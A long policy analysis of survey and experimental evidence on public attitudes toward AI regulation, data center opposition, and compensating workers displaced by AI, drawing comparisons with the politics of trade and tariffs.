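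People who are optimistic about AI also tend to trust regulators, so optimism and trust are hard to separate. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that people who were more excited than concerned about AI generally trusted regulators more, including their own country's. In Greece, for example, 62% of people who were mainly excited trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned.

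### Who answers online surveys

The two surveys in the table used online samples, which are especially unrepresentative in poorer countries. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. More than 80% of the Indian employees in the same survey said they regularly used AI at work. But when Pew Research Center interviewed Indians face to face, only 14% said they had heard or read a lot about AI.

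Lundgren and Tallberg had similar trouble in India, where 58% of their respondents had advanced education and 5% had little. To correct for this, they gave some respondents about 17 times the average weight, so a few people had a large influence on the Indian results. About 53% of the Indian sample also failed a demanding test of whether they were reading carefully, but leaving out inattentive people didn't change the main findings.

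In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, differences between countries remained after adjustment for age and education. But an adjustment can't account for the opinions of people who are never online, which could shift the results in either direction. Pew found that less educated people are generally more concerned about AI, so the online surveys probably overstate optimism in India and Nigeria. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg found that less educated people were also less likely to agree that AI requires regulation. A complete sample might therefore show more worry about AI in these countries but no more demand for rules.

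Pew's interviews, mostly done by phone or face to face, also suggest that enthusiasm for AI is rare. In the median country, 16% of people were more excited than concerned about AI, and the share did not exceed 30% in any country. However, online sampling alone doesn't explain the high trust in India's government, since Pew's figure of 89% came from face-to-face interviews.

### Wanting both AI and safety in Europe

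Europe has the best examples of publics that use AI and still want rules. Stanford HAI reports that in most European countries, about half of employees regularly use AI at work. In every European country that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, a majority said AI regulation is needed.

Europeans sometimes favor AI innovation over regulation. Google and Ipsos asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation. Germans chose innovation by 63% to 37% and the French by 65% to 35%, wider margins than the global result of 58% to 41%. Yet Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

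The results probably differ because the surveys offered respondents different alternatives. Google and Ipsos offered protection for industries, an economic curb, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg offered protection for people. Many Germans seem willing to let AI disrupt businesses but not to let it endanger people. A government would be wrong to treat the Google and Ipsos result as permission to drop safety testing.

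India showed the opposite combination, with the highest share choosing to protect industries (54%) but one of the weakest preferences for safety over innovation. South Africa and Ireland also leaned toward protecting industries.

### Countries that fear being left out

People in poorer countries may worry that AI's gains will go to American and Chinese companies. If they see safety rules as a way for rich countries to protect their lead, they might oppose those rules even while wanting a larger share of the benefits.

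Gillespie and colleagues found that 76% of people were at least moderately concerned that unequal access to AI would put some people at a disadvantage. The question did not distinguish between inequality across countries and inequality within them. In emerging economies, 46% said they had experienced or observed job losses from AI, compared with 34% in advanced economies.

There is little sign that this worry turns people against rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred international rules to national ones in the three countries where the worry seems most likely, by 7 points in South Africa and about 5 in India and Brazil. People who feared that foreign powers would use safety rules to hold their country back should have preferred national rules. Only the Chinese, who live in one of the two leading AI powers, preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference.

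The EU has some of the strictest AI laws, and many people in parts of the developing world also trust it to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center found that majorities did in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia, but roughly a third or fewer did in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico. This evidence is indirect, because trust in a regulator depends heavily on what people think of it in general.

None of these surveys told people that a safety rule might delay their own country's access to AI or make it more expensive. Support for international rules could fall if a rule had either effect. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by government. Lundgren and Tallberg link this to research showing that people turn to other bodies when they doubt their state can manage a complex problem. People can therefore lack confidence in their country's regulators without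 objecting to safety.

Governments have their own reasons to emphasize access and growth. Britain started a series of international summits in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit. When New Delhi hosted in February 2026, the event was called the AI Impact Summit. That name suited the Indian government, which wanted to talk about what AI could do for development, but it doesn't show what Indian voters think about testing dangerous models.

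In the United States, the government and the public differ widely on how to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the government's current approach as favoring innovation, self-regulation by companies, and national rules. In their experiment, that was the least popular of the eight possible combinations across the seven countries, and Americans clearly preferred safety. So when a government says that safety rules would deprive its people of AI's benefits, its position is not reliable evidence of whether those people would accept the loss.

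## When gains look concentrated, which curbs do people want?

Many people already expect most of AI's gains to go to the rich. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy organization, partnered with Ipsos to survey American workers for its report *AI at Work* (2026). Of those surveyed, 51% said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, 6% said most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven said nobody would benefit.

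Workers also expect AI to help some of them more than others. In the Groundwork survey, 46% of college graduates thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education. Gallup's findings suggest these expectations may be right. Employees who use AI at work say it makes them faster and more creative, but they are more likely to have good jobs already (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*).

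Some of this suspicion isn't specific to AI. In Blue Rose Research's polling slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, 64% of Americans said things in the country are "rigged for the elite" and 26% said they are mostly fair. Someone who thinks the whole economy is rigged will expect the rich to gain most from any new technology. So it is hard to tell whether people's views on AI policy come from what they expect of AI or from older grievances.

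### How Blue Rose asked about AI's gains

In March 2026, Blue Rose, the firm of Democratic data analyst David Shor, asked Americans how much they trust leaders in government and technology who say that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone". It found that 36% trusted that statement and 56% distrusted it. A person could distrust it because they expect the rich to take the gains, because they expect no gains, or because they distrust leaders in general. Blue Rose didn't ask who would gain from AI, and this was its closest question. Even so, Blue Rose wrote on one of its slides that Americans worry they "won't reap the benefits" of AI, and Gizmodo went further in *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

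Blue Rose also asked 6,594 people which of two priorities was more important for the government in managing AI's growth. One was to help "American workers who lose their jobs to AI" by funding new jobs and basic benefits, even if that meant "limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit from AI". The other was to give those companies incentives to innovate and beat the rest of the world, even if this let them "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Helping workers was chosen by 58% and company incentives by 20%, while 22% were unsure. Helping workers led among both Harris and Trump voters.

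The question's wording favors that result. The drawback of helping workers is that technology companies make less money, which many people wouldn't mind, while the drawback of helping companies is that Americans lose their jobs. A more balanced question might have used higher taxes or China getting ahead as the drawback of the workers' program.

In the same survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned when the question gave no cause. The second question covers job loss from any cause, including AI, so logically its figure should be at least as high. Mentioning AI probably reminded people of a threat they hadn't been thinking about.

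Despite these flaws, the survey gives some idea of what help people want. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI, 54% chose making sure there were new jobs, 17% chose giving people money and 15% wanted no intervention. The wording of this question is less of a problem because it didn't offer anyone to blame.

The last slide, which explains the purpose of the research, compares more than 1,000 political videos by how much they increased support for Democrats. It shows that populist messages about AI did better than those on other topics. The sample script promises a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires, but doesn't mention testing AI systems. A politician could therefore win votes by appealing to anger about concentrated gains without offering any safety rules.

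### Protecting jobs or helping workers adapt

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2024) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis to find groups of people who gave similar patterns of answers.

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes four types of belief about AI. People of one type expect AI to assist workers and give consumers lower prices and better products. People of another type see AI as a threat that will harm consumers and replace workers' skills. This view comes close to a belief in concentrated gains, because if consumers and workers both lose, only the businesses that use or sell AI can gain.

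People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt, while more optimistic people preferred help with adapting. Dolan's examples of delaying policies are heavy regulation of businesses and bans on some automated systems, and the examples of help with adapting are retraining and funding for higher education. This split makes sense because retraining is useful if AI creates new jobs that people can train for, but someone who expects AI to replace workers everywhere would see little point in it.

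This is a correlation, and people's existing politics may shape both their beliefs about AI and the policies they prefer. Delaying job loss is also a different aim from preventing a catastrophe. Borwein and colleagues compared two responses to economic harm, so their results can't show whether people who feel threatened would give up safety testing to get job protection, and these people might well want both.

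*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought technology would complement workers, and they favored long-term responses. The public was more likely to think it would replace workers, and preferred protection against short-term harm. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted, as far as they could, for differences in the makeup of the two groups.

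Officials may therefore offer retraining to people who want to keep their current jobs, and a politician who promises to stop automation could then win those people's support. But local politicians were more skeptical of technology's economic benefits in communities that earlier automation had affected heavily, so more officials may come to share the public's view if AI visibly eliminates jobs.

So far, job losses from technology seem to be a weaker political issue than job losses from other causes. Battiston and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Borwein and colleagues that automation and AI do not increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers the way offshoring does. A worker can blame a factory's move abroad on a particular company and country, but when software takes over part of a job over several years, it is harder for a campaign to single out who is responsible.

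### What workers want after watching AI do their job

People may react differently when AI threatens their own work. Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig tested this in a 2025 experiment. They showed workers videos of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, doing the most frequent core task of the workers' own occupation. *What if you see it?* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the experiment included about 6,000 people and was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

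Battiston and colleagues report that seeing the threat in the videos affected workers' support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not their support for ordinary redistribution. The videos presumably raised support for restrictions.

Battiston and colleagues' own experiment used short political statements about the whole economy and had a different result. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. The pessimistic statement also raised by 12 percentage points the share of people who mentioned job losses when asked why politicians should or shouldn't intervene. Perhaps people think about fairness when they consider the whole country and about prevention when they consider their own job.

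In an experiment summarized by National Affairs, researchers gave people different dates for the arrival of advanced AI (2026, 2030 or 2060). Taken together, the messages made people more worried about technological unemployment but did not change their support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income. This may be because a date is more abstract than, say, a video of a chatbot doing part of their job.

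Workers might prefer restrictions to redistribution because a job gives them more than money. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. He asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their job. Most would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. Only about a quarter valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The rest valued it mainly for purpose, social contact or status, and these motives were about as common among low earners as among high earners.

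A cash payment would leave that 20% worse off, so they have reason to prefer a rule that preserves their jobs. But most workers would take the money, so attachment to work can explain only part of the result. Workers may also doubt that the money would come. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

The experiment by Anelli and colleagues does not show what workers meant by regulating AI. A worker who has just watched software do her job is probably thinking of limits on where companies can use it. A law requiring tests of whether AI can help make biological weapons would not protect her job.

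### Safety standards or a ban

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is a more direct test of whether people want safety rules or blunter measures, because it made likely voters choose between them. The institute, an advocacy group, wrote the questions and ran the poll itself, using opt-in online panels.

| Options offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
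| Safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have applied to AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Most support for it seems to be a rejection of having no rules, as the AI Policy Institute argues. If the same voters answered both questions about a ban, at least 42% of them chose it over no regulation but not over standards. That 42% is two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation.

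Replacing the standards with a ban also raised the share who preferred no regulation from 8% to 17%. Some of those additional people probably want rules but think a ban would be worse than nothing, like the person in the invented example who gains 500, so a legislature that offered only a ban would lose their support.

The most common ranking in the poll seems to be standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. In the invented example, only people whose gain is between about 211 and 250 would rank the options this way. The ranking becomes much more common if people think standards would prevent almost as much harm as a ban. The poll's wording encouraged that belief, because the standards included guardrails to stop AI from being used to make biological weapons or from escaping human control. Real testing laws can't guarantee that much protection, so the 66% to 21% result probably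 overstates how much support such a law would get against a ban, especially after an accident that the tests had failed to prevent.

These results are still evidence against the idea that people who expect no share of the gains will demand a ban. Most American workers expect owners and executives to gain most from AI, yet only about a fifth of likely voters preferred a ban to standards. But the institute didn't ask its respondents who would gain, so the people who feel most excluded could be the ones who chose the ban.

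The poll also left out economic measures, which may be more popular than a ban among people who resent concentrated gains. For example, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

### Distrust of rules that companies write

People who think AI mainly benefits its owners might also suspect that AI companies write safety rules for their own benefit. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of Americans thought the companies' proposed rules mainly served the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, and 33% weren't sure or didn't know enough to judge.

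Safety rules remain popular despite this distrust. In the same survey, 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. So at least 32% of respondents must have both thought the companies' proposals were self-serving and supported independent review.

Distrust of companies may instead lead people to want a stronger regulator. In Verasight's survey, 49% of respondents thought the government should have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, and 16% thought the company should. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

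Verasight asked about independent review without saying who favored it, though, so support could still fall if opponents of a testing law told voters that AI companies backed it.

### The spread of local opposition to data centers

Opposing data centers is the main way Americans have acted on their dislike of AI development rather than just answered questions about it. This opposition spread quickly in 2026. On April 7, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the first ballot measure of its kind. That month, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the whole year. By late October, 41 were on the November ballot alone (Merino, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, 2026). By November 4, voters had decided 47 measures and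 favored tighter controls in 46 of them (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

Local officials have also acted without a public vote. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers after state regulations* (2026) reported that cities in California passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October. State governments have been more divided. According to the government relations firm MultiState, New York's governor launched a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers, while Maine's governor vetoed one, and more communities then turned to ballot measures.

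Residents usually force a vote only where opposition is already strong, so the 46 wins out of 47 make Americans look more united against data centers than they are. In a national poll from September 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby.

### Why towns object

Officials mostly give local reasons. Jeffrey (2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, writes in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* that the town passed a five-year moratorium because residents were worried about water. He says one large data center can use as much water as the whole town. Officials in Memphis, Tennessee, listed electricity and water demand, backup generators, noise and air quality, among other concerns, and officials in Marshalltown, Iowa, gave a similar list. In the cases Greenwood describes, nobody mentions concentrated wealth or dangerous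 AI models.

However, official reasons don't always reflect what residents think. American cities control zoning and building permits but have very little power over AI companies' profits or the safety of their models. A council that wants its moratorium to survive in court will justify it with water and noise, even if the people at the hearing were angry about billionaires.

Some places have also acted when no project was planned. In November, Boise, Idaho, imposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" although it had no applications to build one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes this as a trend across the country. This trend gives some support to Amodei's view that data centers have become a symbol of broader worries about AI. But city officials might have seen what happened elsewhere and wanted rules in place before a developer arrived.

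Many of the restrictions are meant to give officials time to write such rules. The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 30, 2027, to study possible regulations. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a tied vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5 while it worked on permanent rules. Other restrictions do not have this purpose. Monterey Park, a California city of 60,000 people, voted in June on a permanent ban, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

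### Whether local benefits would reduce the opposition

Supporters of data centers argue that the centers bring growth and tax revenue to struggling regions. If opposition comes from a sense that outsiders benefit while residents live with the noise, a better deal for residents should reduce that opposition.

Port Washington offers some evidence that the terms of the deal matter. There, 66% of voters supported requiring voter approval for any tax increment financing district worth more than $10 million, a measure that stopped short of banning data centers. In such a district, a city helps pay for a development out of the extra property tax that the development generates. This delays some of the tax revenue that was supposed to benefit residents, so it makes sense that people who want a share of the gains would demand a say. However, residents who wanted no data center on any terms would have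 voted the same way.

The AI Policy Institute's question about a local data center comes closest to an experiment. Support for a ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards. Those safeguards covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, but also job protections such as retraining for workers, so some of the fall may be a response to an economic benefit rather than to safety rules. None of the options offered residents lower electricity bills or money for schools.

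The institute also says that large majorities in both parties would accept a data center with safeguards. In the question behind this claim, 73% chose a data center with safeguards, but the only other option was one without them. When refusing the data center was also an option, 47% supported building it with safeguards, and more than a third of voters wanted no data center at all, even with a generous package of rules.

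To test the effect of local benefits properly, researchers would describe the same data center to everyone and randomly vary what the town received, such as cheaper electricity, a payment to each household or nothing. They would also vary whether national safety rules applied to the AI systems inside. If the local benefits reduced opposition and the safety rules did not, the opposition would be mostly about what the town gets in return for hosting the data center. If only the safety rules reduced it, a town that votes against a data center might be doing so because it wants national rules that it has no power to pass.

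### Telling people that AI's returns go to owners

In one experiment, Bottan and Preuss (2026) tell participants directly that the gains from AI may be concentrated. They registered the study, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June 2026 with a planned sample of 1,500 people. Participants first watch one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third, a control, covers an unrelated idea in economics.

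Near the end of the survey, a random half of participants read that economists believe AI may increase the returns from owning businesses, shares, software and data centers, and that richer households own most of these assets. They then answer questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital.

But participants answer the questions about regulating AI before they see the message about ownership, so the study can test whether people who learn of concentrated gains want higher taxes on capital, but not whether they want more or fewer AI rules. Bottan and Preuss planned to collect data between June 16 and June 27. The registry entry, last updated on June 18, lists no results.

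The videos could still provide evidence on the link that Borwein and colleagues found. If learning that technology can replace workers makes people more supportive of regulating AI, then beliefs about who loses would be a cause of that support rather than just correlated with it. But with about 500 people watching each video, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 9 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

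If the researchers moved the ownership message to the start of the survey, they could test whether concentrated gains change the demand for safety rules. They would also need to ask separately about safety testing, job protection and bans, because a single index of support for "AI regulation" could rise without showing which measures people wanted.

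## What trade politics shows about losers and compensation

International trade is the usual comparison for the politics of AI because it also makes countries richer while costing some people their jobs. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) point out that globalization destroyed many manufacturing jobs, people in the worst-hit regions became resentful, and populist movements grew as a result. They warn that AI could have similar effects.

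Most people gain from trade through slightly lower prices, while the losses fall heavily on particular places. Suppose imported furniture saves each of 100 million people $50 a year but eliminates 20,000 jobs in a few towns, and each displaced worker loses $40,000 a year. Consumers gain $5 billion a year and the workers lose $800 million. An annual tax of $8 per consumer could fully compensate the workers and still leave each consumer $42 better off. But few people would notice saving $50 over a year, while the closed factories would be obvious to everyone in those towns. The workers would also have more reason to organize than the consumers, as Olson's theory predicts.

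The gains in this example are widely shared, yet there could still be a backlash. If AI's benefits are spread just as thinly, sharing them may do little to win public consent.

### Open markets in return for protection

In 1982, the political scientist John Ruggie used the term "embedded liberalism" for the way Western governments handled this problem after the Second World War. They opened their markets to each other and protected their citizens from the effects with unemployment insurance, other welfare programs and policies to keep employment high. In the late 1990s, Ruggie argued in *Globalization and the Embedded Liberalism Compromise* that the success of postwar trade depended on this agreement between governments and their citizens, and that people were right to worry about losing public support if it collapsed.

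The bargain also included limits on trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, a government could take emergency action if earlier tariff cuts had exposed a domestic industry to damaging competition. A similar bargain for AI could combine payments to displaced workers with a power to delay dangerous systems.

History alone can't show that social protection kept the public supporting open markets after World War II, because Western economies also grew quickly and the United States used its influence to push other countries toward freer trade.

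Ruggie also saw a weakness in the bargain. Companies that can easily move abroad are hard to tax, so open markets can leave governments with less money for the programs that make openness acceptable. AI could cause the same problem if it shifts income from wages to companies that can move their profits to other countries.

### Welfare spending and support for trade

*Government Spending and Public Support for Trade in the OECD* (Hays, Ehrlich and Peinhardt, 2005) tested whether people in developed countries are more willing to accept free trade when their government protects them from its effects. According to the summary in *Risk, Government and Globalization* (Mayda, O'Rourke and Sinnott, 2007), support for trade was higher where unemployment benefits replaced more of a worker's lost income and where governments spent more per unemployed person on programs such as retraining. People who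 worked in industries that compete with imports supported trade less than others did, but the gap was smaller where social protection was stronger.

The result for workers in those industries is the most informative because they are the people compensation is supposed to win over. If generous countries just had more open-minded citizens, support should have been higher in every industry, but we would have no reason to expect the difference to shrink.

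Mayda and colleagues tested the same idea with a 2000 survey of people in nine Asian and nine European countries. They reasoned that if people oppose trade because it makes their income less secure, people who dislike risk should oppose it most, but less strongly where government is large. Both predictions were correct. However, they measured dislike of risk partly with a question about what the government should be responsible for, and the answers could also reflect political views.

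Other evidence is less favorable. Mayda and colleagues cite a study of the United States in which a state's welfare spending had no effect on its residents' attitudes to trade. Social spending and support for free trade were also only loosely related in 2003 figures from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Sweden spent about 30% of its GDP on social programs and the United States about 15%, and Swedes were much more supportive of free trade. But South Koreans were more supportive than Poles, although South Korea spent about 5% of GDP and Poland about 22%.

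### Job losses, assistance and votes

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a US program specifically for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign competition. They can apply for help such as retraining and income support, and their applications give researchers a record of where trade has destroyed jobs.

Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, used this record to study presidential elections. He compared 22,287 applications, covering about 2.1 million workers over eight years, with voting in 3,111 counties, according to his publisher's summary, *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011). In 2004, President George W. Bush lost about one vote for every seven jobs that foreign competition had eliminated, or about 180,000 in total.

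That was only about 0.2 percentage points of the national vote, and Margalit thought Bush probably gained enough votes from trade's contribution to the economy to make up for it. But he estimated that Bush's support fell by more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties, according to a passage quoted by the political science site Good Authority. In Wisconsin, the effect was larger than the swing needed to change the result. A small number of angry losers can therefore matter in a close election even if most voters have gained.

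Bush lost less support in places where the government had approved help for more of the affected workers. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, by Kim and Pelc, found that counties with a history of successful applications for assistance made fewer requests for protection from imports, even when the comparison covered only the steel industry. *Attitudes towards Globalization*, by Harms and Steiner (2023), reviews a study by Ritchie and You which found that Donald Trump did worse in 2016 in counties where more workers had benefited from the program.

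Assistance may also influence legislators. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability of Free Trade* (2014) examined votes in Congress on eleven trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected assistance, which is fairly large, raised the chance of a yes vote by a little over 3 percentage points.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of the money from other differences between places. For example, workers in a county with strong unions may be both better at getting assistance and less likely to vote Republican. Still, the studies use different outcomes and mostly find that compensation reduces the backlash somewhat without eliminating it.

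If AI works the same way, helping displaced workers should reduce demand for curbs that protect jobs, such as taxes on automation. The effect would probably depend on workers actually receiving the help. Margalit's study measured help by how many workers the government approved for it. A law that promised retraining but rejected most applicants might achieve little.

### Telling people that losers can be helped

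Compensation might also win support from people who never receive it. Ehrlich and Hearn tested this in an experiment, *Does Compensating the Losers Increase Support for Trade?* (2014), by telling some participants about Trade Adjustment Assistance. According to Harms and Steiner, the information made lower-income people less protectionist but had no such effect on higher-income people.

This looks like self-interest, since people with little money have more reason to value help if they lose a job. If people had mainly cared about fairness to others, higher earners should have responded too. But higher earners may have supported trade more to begin with, leaving less room for change.

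Stantcheva (2023), in *Understanding of Trade*, found more signs of concern for others in three large US surveys between 2019 and 2023. The best predictor of support for free trade was a belief that it makes the economy more competitive, innovative and productive. People who thought trade harmed some groups still supported it if they believed other policies could help those groups, and they wanted more redistribution rather than less trade.

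Stantcheva also showed some participants a video about whom trade might hurt and how the government could compensate them. It increased support for compensation and left support for free trade unchanged. Because the video covered both the harm and the remedy, the experiment doesn't show whether hearing only about the harm would have reduced support for trade.

If people think about AI the same way, those who expect most of its gains to go to the rich might ask for taxes and payments before asking for a ban. But they would have to believe compensation is possible, and most people in the Blue Rose survey worried that the government had no plan to protect workers.

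### Lower prices against lost jobs

Stantcheva's results help explain why people give trade so little credit for gains that are widely shared. Participants disagreed about whether trade lowers prices at all. Prompting them to think about their gains as consumers did not change their views on trade, but prompting them to think about threats to their jobs reduced their support. *How Employment Framing Affects Trade Preferences*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes earlier research that found the same imbalance, with people responding more to news of lost jobs than to news of lower prices and greater choice.

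A newer experiment on AI had a different result. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) reported a conjoint experiment on generative AI and offshoring with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Participants considered scenarios with different changes in prices and jobs. In every scenario, price changes affected their support at least as much as job changes did.

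The results may conflict because the experiments presented the gains differently. Magistro and colleagues gave participants a price change to weigh against a job change, while Stantcheva's participants had to work out for themselves how much trade saved them. People may care a lot about prices but rarely connect a cheaper product to trade. The sizes of the changes also matter, because a large price cut can outweigh a small job loss. The earlier research also includes an exception, an experiment reviewed by Harms and Steiner that raised support for trade by prompting people to think as consumers.

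According to this explanation, AI's benefits would influence opinion only if people could see that the benefits came from AI. People can easily recognize a free chatbot as a benefit of AI, but a slightly cheaper insurance policy is harder to connect to AI, even if the insurer cut its costs by using AI to process claims.

Participants, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring, though views among Republicans and Canadians were more varied. In their 2024 summary of the research, Magistro and colleagues say that people saw AI as less threatening than globalization but supported it less when it came with job losses. American Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans were more skeptical when it threatened jobs.

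The experiment measured people's support for AI and offshoring, so it can't show how lower prices would affect their support for safety rules. It also measured opinion at only one point in time, before many people had lost work to AI.

### Blaming trade for automation

People react more strongly to losing jobs to foreigners than to losing them in other ways. Margalit found that voters punished presidents much more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than for other job losses. He suggested that a foreign country makes a clear "villain". Stantcheva describes a similar result from an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, who asked people to imagine job losses with various causes. People most wanted protection from imports when the cause was trade, particularly outsourcing to a developing country.

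Workers may blame foreigners for losses that machines cause. The political scientist Nicole Wu studied this using a large US survey from the 2016 election. Harms and Steiner report that people whose jobs were at greater risk from computers were more opposed to free trade, and that Wu sees this as misplaced blame. These people were also more hostile to immigration.

Wu found that the link between automation risk and opposition to trade was at least as strong among people whose jobs imports barely affect, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. This counts against the alternative explanation that computers and imports threaten the same jobs, which would make opposing trade sensible. Her analysis also accounted for education, party and nationalism, although some other difference between workers could still explain the pattern.

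If people misplace the blame for AI's harms in the same way, many of those harmed might demand tariffs and tighter borders rather than changes to AI policy. Polls about AI would then understate the political damage from its job losses. A government could also lose an election over those losses even if no candidate had proposed slowing AI down.

People who lose work to AI may now be less likely to blame something else. In the 2016 survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Navigator Research found that by October 2026, AI had become a priority for many Americans. AI companies also have famous leaders who talk openly about replacing human work, so the public could come to blame these companies as it blamed foreign countries.

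Politicians might still turn resentment of foreigners into support for AI. The Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, proposed using automation and robots in place of immigrant workers. Magistro and colleagues think this idea could appeal to Republicans in the United States. If it did, some voters who worry about their jobs could support acceleration because they see AI as an alternative to immigration.

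### Tariffs that won votes without restoring jobs

Trade restrictions can be popular even when they don't help the people they are meant to help. In 2018 and 2019, the United States put tariffs on many imports, and China and other countries responded with tariffs on American products. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compared places by how much of their industry the American tariffs protected, how much the foreign tariffs hurt them, and how much government compensation they received.

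The American tariffs did not raise employment or earnings in the protected places, even by 2023. The foreign tariffs reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but the damage faded and subsidies made up for some of it.

The tariffs nonetheless seem to have helped the party that introduced them. In the 2024 version of the paper, Autor and colleagues found that people in the more protected places became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and to vote for Trump in 2020. Foreign tariffs weakened this support only slightly.

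Autor and colleagues think the results fit an "expressive" view of politics, in which people vote more to show whose side they are on than to gain from a policy. Voters in a steel town may have liked a president who stood up for steel even if the local mill hired nobody. But the tariffs were only about two years old in November 2020, so many people could reasonably have expected the jobs to come later. The result also depends on comparing places that may have differed in other ways, and the pandemic makes any comparison across 2020 harder.

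A politician could probably win votes in a similar way by taxing automation or banning AI from call centers, even if this saved no jobs. Compensation would then have to compete with restrictions that voters support for their symbolic value. A laid-off worker might prefer a candidate who attacks AI companies to one who offers a well-funded retraining course.

Expressive support could also help safety rules, because voters might back a testing law to show that they want AI companies under control. But a weak law might satisfy them just as well. The tariffs stayed popular in protected places even though they didn't bring jobs, and voters would find it even harder to tell whether a testing law had prevented a disaster.

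### Where safety rules fit in the comparison

In trade, compensation protects open markets from people who want to close them. Open markets correspond most closely to AI itself, not to safety rules, which limit AI.

| Trade | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Open markets | Wide development and use of AI |
| Tariffs and import quotas | Taxes on automation, job protections and bans |
| Help for workers who lose jobs to imports | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI |
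| Safety inspections of imported food and toys | Testing AI models before release |

The research on trade therefore suggests that compensation would make people more willing to accept AI and less eager to tax or ban it. It offers little evidence on whether they would keep supporting safety rules. A person can favor cheap imported toys and still want inspectors to check them for lead, and paying laid-off toy makers wouldn't make the inspections seem less necessary.

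Compensation might still lower support for "regulation" in polls. Some people want AI regulated because they worry about their jobs, and they might lose interest if a government guaranteed their income. People who worry about biological weapons or systems that escape human control would have no reason to change their minds. Overall support could therefore fall by 10 points without any change in support for safety testing.

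Ehrlich (2010), in *The Fair Trade Challenge to Embedded Liberalism*, points out that compensation can build support for trade only if people oppose it because of jobs and income. The fair trade movement also objects to environmental damage and poor labor standards abroad, which retraining American workers doesn't address. Ehrlich and Gahagan (2023), in *The Multisided Threat to Free Trade*, cite growing evidence that people oppose trade for reasons other than its effect on their own finances. They doubt that embedded liberalism, which pairs open trade with compensation for those it hurts, can last.

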